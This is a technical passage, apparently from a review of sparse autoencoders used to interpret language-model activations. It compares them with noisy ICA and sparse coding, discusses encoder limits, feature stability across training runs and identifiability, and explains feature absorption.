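Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, apply this reading to several kinds of SAE, with squared error as the likelihood and the sparsity penalty as the prior. This reading does not describe the codes literally. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small in which about 36 of 16,896 features, or 0.2%, were active on average. If the coefficients followed one exponential distribution, the largest 0.2% would make up only 1.5% of their total, but in the SAE they make up all of it. An exponential variable is never exactly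 zero, so the zeros come from how the SAE computes its codes, not from the prior.

### Non-negative sparse coding and noisy ICA

Hoyer's *Non-Negative Sparse Coding* made the connection to ICA long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Its method minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. The coefficients and the dictionary must both be non-negative, and every dictionary element has length 1. Apart from the sign restriction on the dictionary, this is an SAE loss with codes that are optimised directly instead of computed by an encoder.

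Hoyer points out that if one fixes the size of each coefficient across the data instead of the length of each dictionary element, the objective becomes the negative log posterior of a noisy ICA model with exponential components. The posterior is over the dictionary and the codes jointly, so minimising the objective finds the most probable dictionary and codes together.

The choice of what to fix also affects the prior. Suppose every coefficient has rate b but the elements have different lengths ℓᵢ. Rescaling the elements to length 1 multiplies each coefficient by ℓᵢ and changes its rate to b/ℓᵢ. An SAE with unit-length elements and a single λ therefore assumes that every feature makes the same average contribution to the activations. It applies the same penalty per unit to a rare or weak feature as to a common and strong one.

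*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes an alternative that lets the decoder directions have any length and multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction. Doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient then leaves the loss unchanged, so the penalty can no longer be reduced by lengthening the directions. This objective is equivalent to the unit-length objective after a change of variables, and it makes the same assumption about average contributions.

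### Departures from maximum likelihood

| Maximum likelihood for noisy ICA | Typical SAE training |
|---|---|
| Integrates over all codes for each input | Scores one code |
| Includes the volume around the most probable code | Has no volume term |
| Lets the prior set the scale of the coefficients | Constrains or penalises the lengths of the elements |
| Uses the posterior for each input | Uses one encoder pass |
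| Allows any prior, usually with both signs | Usually requires non-negative coefficients |

The first two differences are the peak approximation of sparse coding, which discards uncertainty about the code and biases the angles between elements. Non-negativity is a different kind of departure because a likelihood method could also use a one-sided prior. Non-negativity can also compensate for the missing volume term.

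If the two elements 60° apart in the earlier example have exponential coefficients instead of Laplacian ones, all the noiseless data lie in the wedge between them. A narrower pair cannot reproduce points near the edges of the wedge without negative coefficients. A wider pair can, but it needs larger coefficients. At 72°, the angle that minimized the penalty in signed sparse coding, the penalty is 7% higher than at 60°, whereas with Laplacian coefficients it was 3% lower.

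The same holds for any complete dictionary without noise. Suppose another dictionary of unit-length elements reproduces all the data with non-negative coefficients. If some data points lie close to each true element, then each true element must be a non-negative combination of the new ones. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so the weights must add up to at least 1, and they add up to exactly 1 only if a single new element has a nonzero weight. The true dictionary therefore has the lowest penalty. This argument does not use independence.

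The argument uses the fact that codes in a complete model are a linear function of x, so it does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries. The exact result also fails when λ is positive, because the shrunken codes leave part of each input unexplained. This residual points into the wedge, so learning tilts the elements towards each other.

An SAE's coefficients, called latents, are non-negative, so a source that takes both signs needs two of them. For example, a source that runs from "male" to "female" along one direction needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. These latents are never active together, and if the source is Laplacian, their correlation is −1/3, so one independent source becomes two dependent latents. Trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lists such pairs among the obstacles to applying dictionary learning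 theory, because their coherence is close to 1.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping the coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. In the paper's example, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

### A ReLU encoder is one step of iterative shrinkage

Iterative shrinkage is a standard way to compute sparse codes. Each step changes the coefficients to reduce the squared error, subtracts a constant from all of them, and sets any negative results to zero. With a step size of 1, the update for the SAE loss is

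s ← ReLU(s + Aᵀ(x − As) − λ/2).

Starting from s = 0, the first step gives

s = ReLU(Aᵀx − λ/2).

This is an SAE encoder with tied weights and an offset of −λ/2 on every latent. If the decoder has an offset b_d, x − b_d replaces x. Zhu and colleagues derive several SAE encoders from sparse coding in this way.

In the running two-element example, with x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the MAP code is (0, 4.5). The first step gives (2.5, 4.5), which wrongly activates the first element. The next two steps give (0, 3) and (0.7, 4.5), and the seventh reaches the MAP code. Only the later steps correct for overlap between elements, because no elements are active when the first step begins. Perpendicular elements don't overlap, so one step gives their exact MAP code.

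A step size of 1 is also too large for most SAE dictionaries. Iterative shrinkage is guaranteed to converge only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which is at least m/n when the elements have unit length. O'Neill and colleagues' SAE has 16,896 elements in 768 dimensions, so m/n is 22 and the guarantee requires a step size below about 0.09. A single step that small, starting from zero, would leave the coefficients far too small.

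Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the form of the single step but learn the encoder weights and offsets during training, so the offsets no longer have to equal −λ/2. The λ in the loss describes the prior, while the offsets only help to approximate the best code. The shrinkage from 5 to 4.5 comes from the prior, so it remains even when the code is exactly optimal.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

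Three other activation functions avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK selects the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number of active latents averages K per input but can vary between inputs. JumpReLU keeps a latent unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. SAEs with JumpReLU usually have an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its size.

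| SAE | Prior on the latents | Is the prior factorial? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Exponential | Yes |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | Zero with some probability, otherwise flat over a range | Yes |
| BatchTopK | As for JumpReLU, with the price set by the average number active | Yes, apart from a fixed total per batch |
| TopK | Exactly K active, all sets of K equally likely | No |

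**JumpReLU.** For a single unit-length element with u = a·x, leaving the latent at zero adds u² to the squared error, and switching it on adds λ to the penalty, so the latent should be active if u exceeds √λ. Zhu and colleagues halve the squared error, so their threshold is √(2λ). As with the ReLU, applying the threshold gives the exact solution for perpendicular elements and is one step of an algorithm otherwise.

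An L0 penalty resembles a spike-and-slab prior. Under this prior, a coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows a spread-out distribution, here uniform between 0 and κ. Each active latent then adds log((1 − p)κ/p) to the negative log posterior, so λ = 2σ² log((1 − p)κ/p).

The match is imperfect because this formula compares a probability, for the zero, with a density, for the other values. The result therefore depends on the units. With p = 0.01 and κ = 10, the logarithm is 6.9, but if we express the same activations in units a hundred times smaller, κ becomes 1,000 and the logarithm rises to 11.5. Integrating over the value of the active coefficient removes this dependence by dividing κ by √(2πσ²), the width of the peak. With σ² = 0.05, the logarithm is then 7.5 in any units. So we need the volume that SAE training leaves out just to define the penalty for an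 active latent consistently.

In practice, the penalty for each active feature is rarely constant. He and colleagues give each latent its own learned threshold and train towards a target of 80 or 160 active features. This target acts more like BatchTopK's limit on active features than like a fixed prior. The thresholds also need an approximate gradient, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the loss exactly the same.

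A TopK sparse autoencoder fixes the number of active latents at K, and no useful factorial prior can do this. If the latents are independent and latent i is active with probability pᵢ, the number of active latents has variance p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₘ(1 − pₘ), which is zero only if every latent is either always active or always inactive. The TopK prior is an independent prior conditioned on exactly K latents being active.

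With 16,384 latents and K = 64, the resulting correlation between any two latents being active is only −0.00006, but the effect on the total number of active latents is much larger. If the latents were independent with the same average count, that count would have a standard deviation of 8, so about a third of inputs would have fewer than 56 active latents or more than 72. TopK forces 64 active latents on every input, including inputs that need only a few. In the running example, a tied encoder with K = 1 correctly codes (3, 4) as (0, 5), but with K = 2 it keeps the spurious 3.

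**BatchTopK.** Keeping the largest latents across a batch is equivalent to applying a single threshold to the whole batch, chosen so that it keeps the intended number of latents. Limiting the average number of active latents has the same effect as an L0 penalty whose λ adjusts until the limit holds. Lubana and colleagues give this form in their general result. Their separate derivation for BatchTopK penalises each input for having more or fewer than K active latents, which is stricter than limiting the average.

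### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder computes and the best codes available for the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE encoder, a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, must have this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. The gap exists even when the data determine every code uniquely.

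The proof assumes non-negative codes and an encoder without offsets. Let P = WₑA be the m × m matrix that maps the true code to the encoder's output before the ReLU.

1. If only feature j is active, with value 1, latent j must output 1 and the others 0. So Pⱼⱼ = 1, and every other entry in column j is zero or negative.
2. If features i and j are both active with value 1, latent i must still output 1. So Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ = 1, which forces Pᵢⱼ = 0.
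3. Repeating this for all pairs makes P the identity matrix, which has rank m. But P passes through n dimensions, so its rank is at most n, and n is smaller than m.

Offsets do not help, because latent j must have an offset of zero to output the right value when only feature j is active and its positive value varies.

The theorem rules out recovering every possible sparse code exactly, but it allows approximate recovery of most codes, and two earlier papers prove results of that kind.

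*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the coefficients are independent, non-negative and often exactly zero, which is an ICA model with a spike-and-slab prior. It shows that one ReLU layer approximately recovers the code if the elements have unit length and low coherence and the offsets subtract the average interference. However, its error measure is an average over all latents. If 1% of latents are active with an average size of 1, an encoder that always outputs zero has an average error of 0.01, so a small error may not show that the encoder has recovered the code.

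Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, address the harder question of which latents are active. They prove that a tied ReLU encoder identifies the active latents with high probability if its weights are already close to the true dictionary and that dictionary has low coherence. They also show that the gradient of the reconstruction error is very small near the true dictionary, which is consistent with a minimum there but does not prove one.

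Their guarantee improves as more features become active, within limits set by the coherence, but their simulations used very few active features. With 4,096 elements in 100 dimensions, the least sparse setting works out to about two. At that level, the theorem's upper bound on the chance that a given inactive latent fires is about 18%, which is too high to be useful with thousands of latents.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. They compared the SAE with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which has an extra hidden layer. Their score is the average correlation between matched true and learned features.

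| What the method is given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The largest MLP scores about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The true dictionary | The MLP scores nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each code separately does best |
| Neither | Sparse coding recovers codes over 10% better than the SAE. Sparse coding and the MLP both recover the dictionary about 10% better |

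The first row is the clearest test of the encoder, because the SAE learned from the correct answers and still fell short. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. The last row shows that poor codes also lead to a poorer dictionary, which matters more for interpretability because researchers use the decoder directions as features. But some of sparse coding's lead may arise because a ReLU encoder cannot output negative coefficients, which the data would include if the coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution, as O'Neill and colleagues describe.

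O'Neill and colleagues also trained all three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The MLP did better than the SAE on both reconstruction and sparsity, with an error of 0.055 against 0.061 and 31 active features against 36. Iterative sparse coding had a higher error of 0.070 but only about 19 features above a small cutoff, so its result is not directly comparable. They say they had not optimised it for this scale.

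O'Neill and colleagues also scored the features by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP's features and about 0.6 for the other two methods. This suggests that a stronger encoder need not produce less interpretable features. But the scoring does not test whether GPT-2 uses the features, so it does not settle Bricken and colleagues' worry about such encoders.

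### Variational autoencoders restore part of the integral

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that outputs a distribution over codes, q(s|x), instead of a single code. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x|A) ≥ E_q[log p(x|A, s)] − KL(q(s|x) ‖ p(s)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is exact when q equals the true posterior. With a linear decoder and a sparse prior, this is a direct attempt at the likelihood that SAE training replaces with a single point.

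How much of the volume term it restores depends on the shape of q. Suppose q treats the coefficients as independent, with means μᵢ and variances vᵢ. The expected squared error is then

‖x − Aμ‖² + v₁‖a₁‖² + … + vₘ‖aₘ‖².

Uncertainty about a coefficient adds more to the expected reconstruction error when its element is long, so the elements no longer grow without limit. In a complete model with little noise, the variance that maximizes the bound is σ²/‖aᵢ‖², which gives the bound a term −Σ log‖aᵢ‖. The corresponding term in the ICA log-likelihood is −log|det A|. The two terms are equal when the elements are perpendicular, but otherwise |det A| is smaller than the product of the lengths.

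An independent q therefore corrects the lengths of the elements but not their angles. For Laplacian sources 60° apart, the fitted elements would still be about 72° apart, as in sparse coding. A Gaussian q with a full covariance matrix can represent the overlap between elements and recovers the whole determinant. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) uses such a q with a Laplacian prior and unit-length elements. It also learns a separate prior scale for each coefficient, so it doesn't assume that all features contribute equally on average.

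The penalty changes as well. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) trains a VAE on image patches with a linear decoder and Laplacian distributions for both the prior and q. If the prior has scale 1 and q has mean μ and scale c, the divergence for one coefficient is

|μ| + c exp(−|μ|/c) − log c − 1.

For large |μ| this is an L1 penalty plus a constant. Near zero the penalty is rounded, so it does not push uncertain coefficients to exactly zero. The same paper adds a single variable that scales all the coefficients of a patch, which is a natural way to represent the shared contrast that makes image coefficients dependent.

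A variational method needs a prior that suits its codes. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied an SAE that combines TopK with a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian q. The released code fixes the variance of q at 1 and never samples from q. The divergence between q and the prior then reduces to half the sum of the squared means, so the model is a TopK SAE with an extra penalty on squared activations. Baker and Li confirmed this by matching five implementation details one at a time until the results no longer differed.

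When the encoder learned the variance and sampled from q, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the divergence from the loss raised it only to 0.351, so the prior was not the main cause of the drop. The sampling noise was added before the TopK selection and was at least 80 times larger than the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped. Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active features, compared with 32 expected by chance.

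This failure is specific to one combination, not to variational inference in general. The divergence applies to the values before selection, but the decoder receives only the selected values, so the loss is not a bound on the likelihood of a sparse model. A spike-and-slab prior would make selection part of the model. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) uses such a prior with variational inference, partly because a Laplacian prior shrinks coefficients towards zero even when they are active.

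### Judging the model and the encoder separately

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem is ordinary sparse dictionary learning, and the inner one restricts the codes to those the encoder can compute. Separating them helps in deciding whether an SAE is a form of ICA, because the usual arguments for and against concern different parts.

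The argument for calling an SAE an approximate noisy ICA estimator depends on the outer problem. With an L1 penalty, the assumed model has independent, non-Gaussian coefficients, a linear dictionary and Gaussian noise, as Hoyer observed. This description is only approximate for TopK.

The MAP code of an ICA model is linear only in the complete, noiseless case, so the common objection that ICA has a linear encoder and an SAE does not applies only there. The SAE encoder's real weakness is that it isn't nonlinear enough. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, whereas the region where a MAP coefficient is active usually has a bent boundary, because whether the coefficient is active depends on which other elements are in use. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. In a TopK SAE, whether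 a latent is active also depends on the other latents, which allows more flexible regions, but a fixed K suits concepts that all need the same number of latents.

The objection that nothing enforces independence is stronger. Averaged over the data, the L1 penalty depends only on the mean of each latent, so it is the same for two latents that are always active together as for two with the same means that are never active together. The ICA likelihood includes a determinant, which makes it favor independent latents when the prior is correct. The SAE loss has no determinant, so independence is an assumption of its factorial prior that the loss does not enforce.

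Lubana and colleagues point out that the SAE loss also assumes independence between inputs. The loss is a sum over tokens, which amounts to a prior under which the codes of successive tokens are independent. Language model activations are far from independent across tokens. In their measurements, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neighbouring patches of an image and shows that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged.

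Standard ICA also ignores the order of the data, so this does not distinguish the two methods. Ignoring order does not by itself make the dictionary wrong, because with unlimited data the best dictionary for a shuffle-invariant loss depends only on how often each activation occurs. But it discards information about which activations are neighbours, which can be useful. When Mencattini and colleagues added a term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches, their SAE recovered known features better in 288 of 300 artificial settings. They generated that data with the kind of spatial structure their method assumes, so the result shows how much such structure can help when it is present.

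## Do sparse autoencoders recover stable and true features?

Researchers test SAE features in two main ways. They train several SAEs on the same activations and check whether the features match, or they train an SAE on artificial data with a known dictionary and check whether it recovers that dictionary. Only the first test is possible for a language model, because nobody knows the model's true features.

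If two SAEs both find the true dictionary, their features must match, so agreement between runs is necessary for recovery. If a feature and its closest match in another run are 36° apart (a cosine of 0.81), at least one of them is 18° or more from the true feature they are supposed to represent. The exception is when the dictionary is too small to hold all the true features, because two runs can then learn different subsets of them and both be right.

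But agreement between runs does not establish recovery, because every run can have the same error. For Laplacian sources 60° apart, sparse coding learns the same elements on every run, but they are about 72° apart, so each is about 6° off. PCA is an even clearer case because it usually returns the same perpendicular directions every time, whatever the angles between the true ones.

### How often features reappear

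Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds for the initial weights, and found that the SAEs learned substantially different features. Song and colleagues (2025), however, argued that TopK SAEs are stable as measured by the cosine similarities between matched dictionary elements, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello.

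In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. All the runs used the same activations in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder direction.

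The best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14, so chance cannot explain such matches. The threshold is still loose, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46°, so two perpendicular features in one SAE could both match the same feature in another. This seems to have been rare, since strict one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (In a separate comparison across models, the same layer and dictionary size gave 45% stable and 8% unstable features.) The unstable share ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% for a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M. It fell at first with longer training, but levelled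 off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automated descriptions of unstable features were often about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

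As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether features are stable can therefore reveal a problem that would be missed by checking only whether their descriptions are plausible.

### Different directions in the same subspace

The unstable features of different runs are more alike as a group than individually. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable features, and the subspace they span in one run captures another run's unstable features almost as well as it captures those from the same run. Different runs seem to divide roughly the same region of activation space into different features.

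Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these features, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, and their learned directions matched the true ones poorly.

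The data contained information about those 20 features that the SAE had missed. Gerasimov and colleagues took points with one active unstable latent, subtracted the well-recovered features, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's directions were. This procedure isn't a practical training method, because it requires knowing the number of true features in the plane.

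The TopK loss itself is one plausible reason. Suppose two non-negative latents are always active together and all the data lie in the wedge between their true directions. With K = 2, any pair of directions whose wedge covers the data gives zero loss, so the pair the SAE learns depends on its initial weights. An L1 penalty selects the narrowest of these wedges, which is the true one if some data points lie close to each true direction.

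L1 SAEs are indeed the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, which used 16,384 latents throughout.

| SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
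| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K. In this table, better reconstruction generally goes with lower stability, but not always. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained the same fraction of variance (0.902) as a TopK SAE with 80, but 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE.

The L1 SAE also has the loss closest to that of a noisy ICA model. Its stability is encouraging but does not show that its features are more accurate, because the L1 penalty can bias every run in the same direction.

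Whitening the data, as ICA usually does, also helps make SAE features stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE to be closer to the error on whitened activations, fewer features were unstable, but the SAE explained much less of the original variance. They got better results by building a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often across several runs and training it briefly. This SAE had few unstable features and nearly the usual reconstruction quality.

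### Why studies of stability disagree

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Following Paulo and Belrose, they paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, one to one. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

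For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, the two pairings chose the same counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2.2% of features passed the full test. With 50 million tokens, these figures rose to 83% and 29%. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so one SAE can reconstruct almost as well as another while having mostly different features.

ReLU SAEs again shared a larger percentage of their features with the reference than BatchTopK SAEs did. At 50 million tokens, the percentages were 47% for ReLU and 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma, 30% and 18% on Qwen3-8B, and 32% and 15% on Pythia-160M.

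These numbers may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same features, which seed studies cast doubt on.

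The choice of measure may explain why Song and colleagues were more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues based their favourable verdict on cosines between dictionary elements, whereas Paulo and Belrose also looked at whether the encoder and decoder agreed. Suppose half of an SAE's features have a match with a cosine of 0.98 and the other half have one of 0.64. The mean cosine is 0.81, which sounds stable, but only half of the features pass a threshold of 0.7. Fewer still may pass if the encoder directions have to match as well. Architecture does not explain the difference in optimism, because Song and colleagues' verdict concerned TopK SAEs, which were among the least stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison.

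### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Neither measure shows whether two SAEs activate the same features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues account for this by calling an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give the same codes as well as the same dictionary, up to order and sign and within some tolerance. Their definition doesn't refer to a true dictionary, so an SAE could meet it without recovering the true features.

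They then prove that a fixed dictionary does not always determine the codes. Four elements in the plane illustrate their construction: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If each input may use two of them, the point (3, 3) has two exact codes: one with coefficients 3 and 3 on the first two elements, and another with coefficients 2.24 and 2.24 on the last two. Both use two elements, so a loss that only counts active latents is the same for both. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose coefficients add up to 4.47 instead of 6.

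The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but doesn't show that training produces them. In the proof, all the dictionary elements lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. To match this construction, an SAE with 40 active latents would need to fit its whole dictionary into 40 dimensions, which would be very odd for activations with 768 dimensions.

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on Pythia-160M. After one-to-one matching, the mean cosine between the dictionaries of two runs was 0.81. The overlap between their sets of active latents was only 0.40, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. This overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

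### When two SAEs have to agree

A classical condition for unique codes is the restricted isometry property. It requires

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every s with at most k nonzero coefficients, where δ is below 1. In other words, any k elements must be roughly perpendicular. For the two elements of the running example, δ is 0.6, the same as their coherence. The condition is impossible to check directly for a large dictionary, because 4,096 elements have about 10⁹⁶ subsets of size 40.

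Nelson and colleagues relax this condition by requiring the inequality only for sets formed by combining the active elements of two random inputs. To measure how well a dictionary satisfies the relaxed condition, they compute the eigenvalues of each set's matrix of dot products and average their squared deviations from 1. This equals the sum of an element's squared cosines with the others in its set, averaged over the set's elements.

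For SAEs on Pythia, a penalty on this quantity lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114. In 768 dimensions, 80 random directions would score about 0.103, so with the penalty the elements were spread out almost as well as random directions. Without the penalty, they don't seem to spread out this far. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and also found the most overlap when the loss didn't penalize it.

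The positive theorem of Nelson and colleagues says that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet the following conditions:

- The relaxed isometry condition holds with δ below 1.
- For every element, some two inputs have that element and no other in common. Any two elements also occur in active sets that do not overlap.
- For each active set, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region with positive volume.
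- The data are bounded, and the encoder gives the least-squares coefficients for the elements it selects.
- The reconstruction error is below a certain bound for every input.

As the error goes to zero, so does the difference between the two SAEs. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument. Each active set spans a subspace, a small error forces the subspaces of the two SAEs to line up, and the intersections of these subspaces give the elements. The proof does not require the coefficients to be independent. The third condition is stronger than the one in the original paper, which Nelson and colleagues found insufficient when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

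The bound on the error is severe. It equals

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

where ζ measures how varied the codes are and cannot exceed their length. Even 80 random directions in 768 dimensions have a δ of about 0.75. With k = 40, the bound is then roughly 0.001ζ. For inputs of length 1 the codes have length at most about 2, so the error vector must be shorter than about 0.002. The SAEs on Pythia leave errors with a typical length of about 0.4.

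The theorem therefore gives conditions under which SAEs would agree, but it does not apply to the SAEs people train. The standard encoder also generally does not give least-squares coefficients, because of its amortisation gap. In principle, one could use the same argument to compare an SAE with the true decomposition, if that decomposition also met the conditions. But nobody can check those conditions for an unknown dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAE recovers the true decomposition.

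### What the modified SAE gained

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three stages. They used AbsTopK to allow negative coefficients, then added the penalty on overlapping elements (iSAE), then replaced the one-pass encoder with five steps of an iterative method (iSAE-ME). The table compares pairs of runs on Pythia and on artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions.

| SAE | Artificial data: mean cosine | Artificial data: overlap of active sets | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: mean cosine | Pythia: overlap of active sets |
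|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly stable, and its squared error is 0.001, compared with 0.447 for TopK. Part of that lead arises because the true coefficients take both signs, so a TopK SAE needs two latents for each feature, or 8,192 in total, and it has only 4,096. The comparison between AbsTopK and iSAE-ME is fairer, and most of the remaining gain came from the better encoder. When Nelson and colleagues computed new codes for the AbsTopK dictionary with a standard iterative algorithm, its overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

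On Pythia, the same encoder made agreement worse. The iSAE-ME had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. AbsTopK had the highest overlap, equivalent to about 31 shared latents out of 40, but a higher error than TopK. None of the three variants improved on TopK in both error and overlap. Results were similar on DINOv2, a vision model, except that the iSAE had the highest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining problem. Real activations may also not follow a sparse linear model with 4,096 features, which would give a more flexible encoder more ways to fit them.

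### Feature absorption

Dependence between features can produce errors that more stable training would not remove. Many features in language imply others. For example, a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog. In what is called feature absorption, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by building "dog" into the golden retriever latent and switching the dog latent off for golden retrievers.

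To see why it happens, let the parent feature (dog) and the child feature (golden retriever) be perpendicular unit vectors p and c. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs, where x = p. Both occur in another 10%, where x = p + c. The child never occurs alone, and the remaining inputs are zero.

The true dictionary is {p, c}. The absorbed dictionary is {p, (p + c)/√2}, whose second element is a unit vector that combines both features. Representing p + c takes one latent with coefficient 1.41 in the absorbed dictionary and two latents with coefficient 1 each in the true one. The table gives each dictionary's SAE loss at λ = 0.1, computed with its best code, which includes the usual shrinkage.

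| Input | Share of inputs | Loss, true dictionary | Loss, absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 0.1950 | 0.1389 |
| Average | | 0.0390 | 0.0334 |

The absorbed dictionary lowers the average loss by 14%. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce its codes with two filters: p − c, which gives 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is present, and √2c, which detects the child. An L0 penalty also favours absorption, since the average number of active latents falls from 0.4 to 0.3. TopK with K = 1 does too, because the true dictionary can then reproduce only one of the two features in p + c.

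The first latent would miss a third of the dogs if used as a dog detector, even though its decoder direction is exactly right. Adding the second element to an activation to insert "golden retriever" would also insert "dog".

Absorption depends on the child rarely or never occurring without its parent. If the child c occurs alone, the absorbed dictionary cannot reproduce it with non-negative coefficients and leaves at least half of its squared length unexplained. With λ = 0.1, the true dictionary has the lower loss once the child occurs alone more than about 12% as often as with its parent.

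Restoring the missing determinant would not prevent absorption. The true filters and the absorbed filters, p − c and c, have the same determinant, but the absorbed filters lower the first latent's average output from 0.3 to 0.2. With a Laplacian prior whose scale is fitted to each output, the absorbed filters therefore have a higher ICA log-likelihood, by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 per data point. Centring the data first reduces the difference to 0.27 but doesn't reverse it. The problem is that both this ICA model and the SAE assume independent features.

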